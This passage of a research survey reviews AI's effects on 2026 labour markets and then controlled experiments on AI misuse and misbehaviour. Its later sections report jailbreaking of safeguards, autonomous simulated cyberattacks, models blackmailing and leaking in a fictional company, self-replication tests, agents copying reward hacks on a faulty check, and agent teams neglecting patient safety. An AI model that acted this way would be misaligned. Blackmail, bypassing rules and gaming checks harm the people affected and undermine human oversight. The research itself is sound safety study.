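Other countries have had very high unemployment and remained democracies. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues point out that the United States had very high unemployment in the 1930s but no similar swing to extremists. In 2013, more than a quarter of the labour force was unemployed in both Spain and Greece. Greek politics became much more extreme, and the neo-Nazi party Golden Dawn entered parliament in 2012. But Golden Dawn never joined a government, and both countries continued to hold free elections and change governments peacefully.

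The speed of the job losses doesn't explain the difference. Unemployment roughly quadrupled in Germany in four years. It also rose very quickly in the United States, and more than tripled in Spain and Greece within about six years. Speed may matter more for health, since Stuckler and colleagues found that large rises in unemployment had a greater effect on suicide and deaths from alcohol abuse.

Welfare spending and stable banks probably reduce the danger that mass unemployment poses to democracy, but a democracy can survive without them, at least for a few years. The German studies suggest that spending cuts and bank failures helped the Nazis. Yet democracy survived in the United States, which had thousands of bank failures and no national unemployment insurance until 1935, and in Greece, which made severe cuts in return for emergency loans.

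Political institutions are a more promising explanation. Germany had been a democracy only since the end of the First World War, and the president could let a chancellor govern by decree. King and colleagues cite the economist Roger Myerson, who traces the different outcomes in Germany and the United States to flaws in the German constitution. Spain and Greece had been democracies for only about three decades when the financial crisis reached them, but that was much longer than Germany had been one in 1930.

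Hitler never won a majority in a free election. President Paul von Hindenburg appointed him chancellor in January 1933, soon after his party had lost votes. Even in March 1933, after a campaign of violence and intimidation, the Nazis won only 44% of the vote. The slump helped give Hitler enough support to be a serious candidate for office, but Hindenburg could have chosen someone else.

Four countries are too few to prove which difference was decisive, especially since Germany had also lost a world war and suffered hyperinflation. Still, they show that a democracy can survive unemployment of around 25%.

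### When people were still needed

These cases suggest that unrest from AI-driven unemployment could depend on lost income among people who still have jobs, cuts to public services and whether politicians can find someone to blame, as well as on the unemployment rate. They also suggest that governments can reduce the danger. Brüning was cutting spending while tax revenue fell and foreign lenders refused to lend, but a government in an AI boom could have far more money to compensate people.

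Past slumps are a much weaker guide to whether people could permanently lose the influence they gain from being needed as workers and soldiers. Factories closed in the 1930s because they had too few customers, and they rehired people when demand returned. The Nazi government needed workers to build weapons and soldiers to use them. It ruled for 12 years, until it was defeated by other countries, which also needed millions of soldiers and factory workers to win.

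Even when unemployment peaked in Spain and Greece, nearly three-quarters of the labour force still had jobs. These workers could strike, and their governments depended on their taxes. The two countries' experience is therefore reassuring about a few years of mass unemployment, but much less so about a society in which hardly anyone's work is worth paying for.

The displaced men in Pennsylvania are a closer parallel in one respect, because many of them never got their old jobs back. But most eventually settled into fairly stable work at lower pay. If AI could do that work too, workers like them would have to depend on savings or on payments from others. No large country has yet had to decide how to treat a population whose labour it no longer needs.

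## What labour-market data show so far

The United States is a long way from mass unemployment. In November 2026 the unemployment rate was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier, and the number of unemployed people had fallen from 7.8 million to 6.9 million (Carbonaro, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, 2026). The main warning sign is that people in their early twenties are getting fewer jobs in the occupations where AI can do the most. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI has caused.

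### Fewer jobs but lower unemployment

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, although economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The unemployment rate still fell by 0.11 percentage points. The jobs figure comes from a survey of employers about how many people are on their payrolls, and the unemployment rate comes from a separate survey of households about who is working or looking for work.

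In the household survey, the number of people with jobs rose by 22,000 while the labour force shrank by 178,000, according to Lichtenberg's *‘Welcome to the new zero’* (2026). The number of unemployed people therefore fell by 200,000. If the labour force had stayed the same size, the unemployment rate would barely have changed.

US employers also have to add far fewer jobs than before to keep the unemployment rate steady. Researchers at the Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, estimated that the number needed fell from about 250,000 a month in 2023 to about 10,000 by July 2025. They attributed the drop to lower immigration. An ageing workforce has a similar effect.

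One month's figures can mislead, though. In *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026), Berger argues that the labour force probably hasn't shrunk over the past year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics updates its population estimates every January but doesn't revise earlier months, so the published figures show a loss of about a million people. An experimental series that corrects for this shows the labour force grew by 337,000, compared with more than a million the year before. Berger attributes the rest of November's odd combination of figures to slow labour-force growth and monthly noise.

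The unemployment rate can also fall because people have given up looking for work. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job is a better check, because few people retire at that age and the measure still includes those who have stopped looking. It was 80.7% in November, the same as in October.

That check leaves out most recent graduates. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined this group in June, July and August 2026. Counting graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't looking as unemployed raised the group's unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points. Even this wider measure showed no statistically significant increase compared with earlier summers. Recent graduates' unemployment also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. A household survey includes few recent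 graduates, so it could miss a modest increase.

### Why 49.6% is not a fall from 60%

In the third quarter of 2026, employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income earned in producing the country's output. The International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) that 2026 was on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

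Economists often use a labour share of about 60%, as Korinek and colleagues do in their model of AI's effects. Such measures usually add an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work, and may leave out income that goes to neither workers nor owners, such as sales taxes. Suppose an economy has $100 of income, of which $50 goes to employees, $5 to self-employed people for their work, and $7 to the government in sales and similar taxes. Employee pay is 50% of the total, but the adjusted measure gives $55 out of $93, or 59%. Comparing the 49.6% with the model's 60% would therefore suggest a ten-point fall that hadn't happened.

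Employees' share of income has fallen, but AI may not be the cause. The share dropped by several percentage points between 2000 and the mid-2010s, long before companies released today's AI systems. More recently, average hourly earnings rose by 3.0% in the year to November, while inflation was near 4%. When firms raise prices faster than pay, more of their revenue can go to profit even if they replace no workers. AI might also lower the share without taking anyone's job, because companies can make large profits from chips and data centres with relatively few employees.

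### The gap for young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, which depends on how many of a job's tasks a language model could speed up.

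Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other jobs. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

Older workers had no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%. Young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a large change in their employment hardly affects the total.

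Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had. The rate at which young workers left jobs exposed to AI fell after 2022, by about as much as in other jobs or more. Base pay changed little, but the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

The strongest reason to suspect AI comes from data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people tended to hand whole tasks to Claude, and didn't fall in the same way where they mostly used it as a helper. The link between this kind of automation and falling employment was strongest for the youngest workers and weakened steadily with age. Interest rates and remote work don't obviously explain that pattern, although the data cover only one company's product.

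### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

Iscenko and Millet (2026) dispute the view that AI is to blame. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, they found that job advertisements in exposed occupations started falling in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, which fits the rise in interest rates better. The US central bank began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before the release. Fortune (2026) reports that other critics blamed excessive hiring by technology companies, remote work or distortions left over from the pandemic.

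Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. For firms they could follow back to 2018, the table shows how much worse employment growth was for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap in employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
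| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points (not statistically significant) |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. Builders, for example, are very exposed to interest rates but not to AI, so higher rates should have hurt them more than office workers. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. But the measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from data before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss what the 2022 rate increases did to software firms and other office employers.

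Past over-hiring at technology companies can't explain most of the gap either. The result is almost the same when computer occupations are excluded, and only slightly smaller when technology firms are excluded. The evidence on remote work is less settled. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study by Lambert and Schindler, based on online professional profiles and job advertisements, in which remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations where people can work from home.

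Adjusting for education changes the estimate most, but it is unclear whether the adjusted estimate is more accurate. The pandemic disrupted the schooling of people now in their early twenties, which could have made employers less willing to hire them for jobs that need a degree. If so, the smaller, adjusted estimate is closer to AI's real effect. But AI may be good at exactly the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

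The timing of the decline is another reason for caution. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accounted for changes in each firm's overall employment and found that the decline became significant only in 2024. They concluded that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall, which makes sense because few firms could have replaced many people with the chatbots of 2023. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that such estimates have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation.

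Young people's employment in exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to other occupations by mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points, to about 17 points below its pre-pandemic level. A return to normal can explain the first 13 points of the fall, but not why it continued for more than three years after that.

The gap may be much smaller in the country as a whole. In a large Census Bureau survey, the difference between the most and least exposed jobs grew by only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, and the true figure could have been zero. In the payroll data, it grew by 13.2 points over the same period. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial firms, and differ mainly on education, health care and public administration. Changes in the survey's population estimates explain part of the discrepancy. Young people may also have found work at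 small or new firms, which are scarce in the ADP payroll data.

Together, these tests indicate that AI has probably reduced some entry-level hiring, especially since 2024. They don't show that AI caused the whole 19%, or that the figure applies to every young worker in the country.

### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

If AI is replacing young workers, firms that use it should be hiring fewer of them than firms that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested this in Denmark, where the government keeps monthly records of everyone's earnings, hours and occupation. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, such as software development, accounting and customer support. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after chatbots arrived.

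By December 2024, chatbots had made no measurable difference to the average earnings or hours of users in Denmark, even those who used them every day. The results rule out an average effect of more than 2%. Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, so something affecting both kinds of workplace must have caused most of the fall.

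About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI programmes had taken on new tasks, such as checking the AI's writing. Most users spent the time they saved on other work. Some moved to better-paid occupations, but too few to raise average earnings.

Comparing firms can miss some of AI's effects. If an accounting firm uses AI to take clients from a rival, the rival may hire fewer people even if it doesn't use AI itself. Firms might also stop recruiting because they expect AI to do the work later. The Danish results also end before AI agents could finish a day's worth of software work.

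In US research cited by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), however, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, relative to firms that didn't, while senior employment changed little. The researchers identified adopters from job advertisements, and Humlum and Vestergaard question how well advertisements capture actual use. Firms that ask for AI skills may also be reorganising in other ways.

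In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen further in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts also ended, and total employment didn't differ significantly between firms that used AI heavily and other firms. The French and Danish results both suggest that young people do face difficulties in exposed jobs, but neither shows that firms using AI are shrinking.

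### The case that unemployment hasn't risen

The Yale Budget Lab tracks the share of workers in each occupation and found that these shares stayed stable over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Large-scale automation should reduce the share of workers in the jobs most at risk, as Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains. The lab's October 2026 analysis again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

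A stable mix of occupations is compatible with the payroll results, because the mix stays the same if a firm hires an experienced programmer instead of a graduate. Data on the mix are also a better guide to AI's effect on jobs than company announcements. In January 2026 Amazon announced 16,000 job cuts while expanding its work on AI, but it attributed the cuts to reducing bureaucracy, Fortune reported.

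Anthropic's study of exposed jobs looked directly at unemployment. It rated occupations by how much of their work people already use Claude to do, giving automated tasks more weight. It compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% whose jobs had no measured exposure. The difference between the two groups' unemployment rates had barely changed since late 2022.

The study's method can detect a difference in unemployment of about one percentage point. It would easily detect a white-collar slump as bad as the 2008 recession, which would double unemployment among the most exposed workers from 3% to 6%, but it might not detect a smaller effect. One percentage point of unemployment in a quarter of the US labour force is about 430,000 people, so AI could have put several hundred thousand people out of work without the study detecting it.

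The study may also miss people who never got a first job, because the survey has no previous occupation to record for them. To include them, the study measured how often people aged 22 to 25 started a job in an exposed occupation. The monthly rate was 14% lower than in 2022, a difference only just statistically significant. Some of the young people who didn't start such jobs may have stayed in an existing job, found different work or gone back to college.

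In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*). He cited June's unemployment rate of 4.2%, roughly equal numbers of job openings and unemployed people, and updated data that still showed no worsening for workers exposed to AI relative to other workers. He didn't expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year. McCrory's employer sells AI, but his conclusion contradicts the repeated public warnings of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and agrees with Yale's independent analysis.

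McCrory's explanation is that AI's abilities remain very uneven. Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the government's database, and people with more expertise get better results from it. The explanation is less convincing than his data, because AI can eliminate jobs without doing all of any one job. If AI halves the time a team of ten needs for its work, and customers don't want more of that work, five people can do it. McCrory accepts that hiring of young people in exposed roles has weakened, and that the outlook would change if AI began to automate innovation.

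AI's effect might also appear in pay before it appears in employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) reports a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. The decline was largest for the lowest-paid workers, but their pay had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so a later slowdown could have happened without AI. The study comes from Apollo, an investment firm. Its wage finding conflicts with the payroll data, which show only small differences in base pay.

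### A small effect or an early stage

These figures are consistent with AI having a small effect on jobs, but also with a large effect that has only just begun. Even in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, most of the damage comes after 2027. Reduced hiring also takes time to shrink a workforce. If a firm with 100 programmers dismisses no one but stops replacing the 10 who leave each year, it will still have 90 after a year.

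The overall unemployment rate can't by itself show whether AI is causing unemployment, because recessions, natural disasters and seasonal changes also affect it. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about claims for unemployment benefits. Comparing workers who are exposed to AI with those who aren't, or firms that use AI with those that don't, would be more informative.

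| Measure | Latest reading | Sign of a large AI effect |
|---|---|---|
| Employment shortfall for exposed workers aged 22–25 | 19% in June 2026 | It widens even as other hiring recovers, and spreads to older workers |
| Rate at which people leave exposed jobs | Lower than in 2022 | Layoffs rise in exposed jobs but not elsewhere |
| Unemployment gap between exposed and unexposed workers | No significant change since 2022 | It grows by a percentage point or more |
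| Employment at firms that use AI | No different from other firms in Denmark or France | These firms cut jobs and their rivals don't expand to replace them |
| Share of people aged 25–54 with jobs | 80.7% in November 2026 | It falls for several years without a recession |

If AI's effect is small, the shortfall for young workers should stop growing and then narrow once hiring returns to normal. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's regularly updated *Canaries Dashboard* tracks this shortfall. The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, tracks layoffs through claims for unemployment benefits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that research based on these claims has found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among Californians with degrees who are exposed to AI. Benefit claims would miss most graduates looking for their first job, since people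 usually need a work history to qualify.

Repeating the Danish study with records from 2025 and 2026 would be especially useful, because that is when firms began using agents that can finish a day's work alone. The original study tested chatbots that mostly helped people with their own tasks.

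## Controlled experiments on AI-aided attacks and on disobedient systems

Statisticians can measure AI's effect on jobs as it happens, but researchers can't wait for an engineered pandemic to find out whether AI made it easier, so they run experiments on parts of the process. In these experiments, AI has helped untrained people a lot with biology problems on a computer and much less with laboratory work. AI agents have also completed long simulated cyberattacks on their own, and some have broken rules or neglected safety without being told to.

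### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, similar people attempt a safe stand-in for part of an attack, such as writing a plan or growing harmless cells. Some use AI, and the others have only the web. Ideally, the organisers assign people to the two groups at random, and graders score the work without knowing who had AI. If 30% of the AI users succeed and 15% of the others do, AI has doubled the success rate, or raised it by 15 percentage points.

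Experimenters often remove the AI's usual safeguards to learn what it could do for someone who had bypassed them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has bypassed the safeguards of every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, but doing so is getting harder. Its experts needed ten minutes to bypass one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

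### Plans on paper

The first trials found little evidence that AI helps attackers. The research organisation RAND randomly assigned 15 small teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that the two groups' plans were about equally viable. But 15 teams are too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

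OpenAI ran a larger trial in 2024 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither increase was statistically significant.

Anthropic found a bigger difference in 2025. Groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had basic internet resources, and others also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet group, and those using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. In groups this small, one or two unusually good participants can change the ratio noticeably.

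Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards when it released Opus 4 in May 2025. It called the decision precautionary, saying it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop biological weapons. The research group Epoch AI concluded that tests of this risk don't provide strong evidence that AI can enable amateurs to build such weapons, but it thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified because the tests made the danger plausible.

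AISI also found that people without a scientific background who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for a virology experiment, compared with people who used only the internet. The ratio between the two groups' success rates was smaller than 4.7. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have.

The largest trial of written plans suggests the opposite for biology. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, asked 527 people with little relevant training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in invented scenarios. One group had only web search, another had an unreleased AI model from the start, and a third planned with web search on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. The 67 experts who graded the plans didn't know which involved AI.

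Uplift counted as material only if AI produced a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scoring scale in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. After Amazon retrained the model and improved its filters, a repeat test no longer found material uplift. In biology, the first test, with about 140 participants, found no material uplift.

This strict rule makes a false alarm unlikely, but it could miss a real effect that appears in only one of the two comparisons. Also, nobody revised a plan without AI, so some of the improvement in the revised plans may have come from having a second day to work on them.

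### Biology problems on a computer

The Virology Capabilities Test contains practical questions about troubleshooting virology experiments and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a newer AI model, notes that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. The test also doesn't measure uplift, because no one in it used the model to carry out a task.

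In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices could use such knowledge. They had 57 people with little biology experience attempt problems from eight test sets, including the virology test, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Participants with access to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9).

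Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The comparison may favor the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use AI or consult colleagues. The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so the novices weren't making full use of the models' abilities. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

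### At the laboratory bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest laboratory trial, found much less uplift. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks they worked four hours a day on harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques. Half could use the leading models of mid-2025 with safety filters switched off.

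Four of the 77 AI users (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 people who had only the web (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without.

With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. AI users did somewhat better on easier measures. About 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. More of them also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

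In an unplanned analysis that combined all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.6. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through hands-on practice. But the AI's advice was also often wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the conversation logs and notebooks for one of the core tasks, which 12 AI users had completed. The original analysis found that 56 AI users had asked for the right materials, which implied that most of them then failed at the lab work itself. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked. Of those 29, 41% succeeded, compared with 21% of the 56.

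Their November 2026 reanalysis also found that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift. But the 41% may overstate what other novices would achieve with better advice, because the 29 who found a workable approach could have been more careful or capable than the rest.

AISI reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The report gives few details of these studies, and motivation could explain the link, since motivated people may both ask the AI more questions and work harder. In Hong and colleagues' trial, heavier AI users did no better at growing cells.

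### Why the results differ

| Trial | Participants | Task | Effect of AI in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Written plan | Not significant |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Written answers | Not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8–10 | Written plan | Scores up to 2.53 times as high |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
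| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | No significant difference in completion |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | About 140 people with little training | Written plan | Not material |

The type of task explains part of the pattern. A model can supply most of a written answer, but it can't do physical lab work, and it can't detect that a sample looks wrong unless someone shows it a picture. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI users never uploaded one.

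Newer models are also better. RAND and OpenAI tested models from 2023, while the trials that found large effects used models from 2025. But Amazon's later trial found no material uplift in biology, so the date of a trial isn't enough to predict its result. Amazon's model may have been weaker at biology than the best models, and Amazon also used a different standard for uplift. If AI raised the average score from 5% to 13%, the eight-point increase would be too small to count under that standard, even though the score would be 2.6 times as high.

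The results also depend on who takes part. Novices may not know what to ask or be able to recognise a wrong answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners. In OpenAI's trial, the biologists gained more than the students, although the difference could have been due to chance. Most of these trials recruited novices, so they provide little evidence about people who already have laboratory skills and are therefore closer to being able to cause harm.

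### From a finished task to mass casualties

Completing every task in the laboratory trial wouldn't have given anyone a weapon. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate steps into one project. An attacker would also have to produce enough of a dangerous agent, spread it effectively and avoid being caught. Failure at any of these stages could prevent a catastrophe.

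Two panels of experts read the AI-assisted biological plans in Amazon's trial and estimated the chance that they would cause mass casualties. The lower of the two panels' averages was 2.6%. The experts had to guess, because nobody carried out the plans. Mass casualties meant at least 100 people, far fewer than in a global catastrophe.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak warn against relying on an attacker's lack of laboratory experience for protection. Their concern is reasonable, since nine novices completed the core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher, and five of them had no AI.

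A small chance of success can still matter if many people try. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people a year attempted to start a deadly epidemic and each had a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding. On average, one would succeed every century. If AI made each attempt 2.6 times as likely to succeed, one would succeed about every 38 years. A trial can help estimate the multiplier for one stage of an attack, but it can't show how many people want to try or how AI affects the other stages.

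### Computer attacks

To test computer attacks, evaluators usually give an AI agent a simulated target and measure how far it gets by itself. The results show what AI can do alone, but not how much it helps a human attacker. The best models completed fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and about half of them two years later. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level challenges, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

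Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. AISI reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. By May 2026, a newer version had completed one of AISI's two simulated attacks in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed one of the two in three of ten attempts. Both companies have since released newer models.

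AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, which is growth of 2.8 times a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* lowered the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or growth of nearly six times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. AISI didn't know whether they were exceptions or the start of faster progress, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

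Attacks on real companies would often be harder, because the simulated networks had known kinds of weakness, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI had also told Mythos Preview to attack and given it access to the network. Even a successful break-in at one company would fall far short of the blackouts on three continents in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts how some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of tests. This is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic's model was unique, but the danger is no smaller when two companies have the same capability.

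Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also catching up with closed models. In July 2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well at computer attacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The narrowing matters because a company can't monitor or update the safeguards on a copy that someone else runs.

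AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations of computer attacks. Cheating can raise a model's score and make it appear more skilled than it is. It is also evidence about whether AI systems follow the rules.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic tested how models would behave if they worked inside an organisation and faced an obstacle to their goals. In one scenario, a model with access to a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Models from every major company tested took harmful actions in such scenarios, including blackmail and leaking secrets. In the most extreme scenarios, some took actions that could have led to a person's death.

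Anthropic called this behaviour agentic misalignment. In its report, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), the company said it knew of no such cases in real use at the time. The experiment showed that models from many developers could choose harmful actions that nobody had requested. Because the scenarios left the models few harmless ways to reach their goals, the results couldn't establish how often this would happen in real use.

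In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain (software that other programs depend on) without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

A disobedient system would also need certain skills to escape human control. AISI tested models on simplified versions of the steps an AI system would need to take to copy itself to other computers. The best model succeeded less than 5% of the time in early 2023, and two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by the summer of 2025. They still struggled with the later steps, and AISI had seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to copy itself. Improvement in these skills doesn't necessarily mean that models have become more inclined to copy themselves.

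### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether AI agents copy each other's cheating. Across 17 experiments, about 20,000 agents had to solve programming problems. One of the automatic checks on their work was faulty and rejected correct code. The rules forbade writing code just to pass the faulty check, but an honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

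When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. Models differed widely. In one experiment, a single accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty check in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

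Cheating spread even when a reviewer caught it. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced that to 12, and two warnings to two. But if the system had already accepted the cheat, most agents cheated even after a warning.

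The cheating didn't always carry over to the next problem. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate fell to 39%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second.

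Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty check. No honest solution could pass, so the cheat also showed agents how to do something they couldn't otherwise do. Even so, the results complicate Kraus's suggestion that other AI agents might help contain a dangerous one. Some agents copied bad behaviour instead of resisting it, although warnings from honest agents often helped.

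### Safety as someone else's job

A team of agents can also cause harm when each agent does its assigned work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

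Some agents worked alone and others in teams of one manager and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point.

Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it, and these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap. Group chats and reviews of each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

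More capable models weren't always worse in teams. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents, at three points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so teams of other companies' models may behave differently. The failures they found resemble the organisational accidents described by Hendrycks and colleagues more than a machine seeking power, because the teams caused harm without any agent having to aim for it.

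### Too artificial, or too easy to recognise

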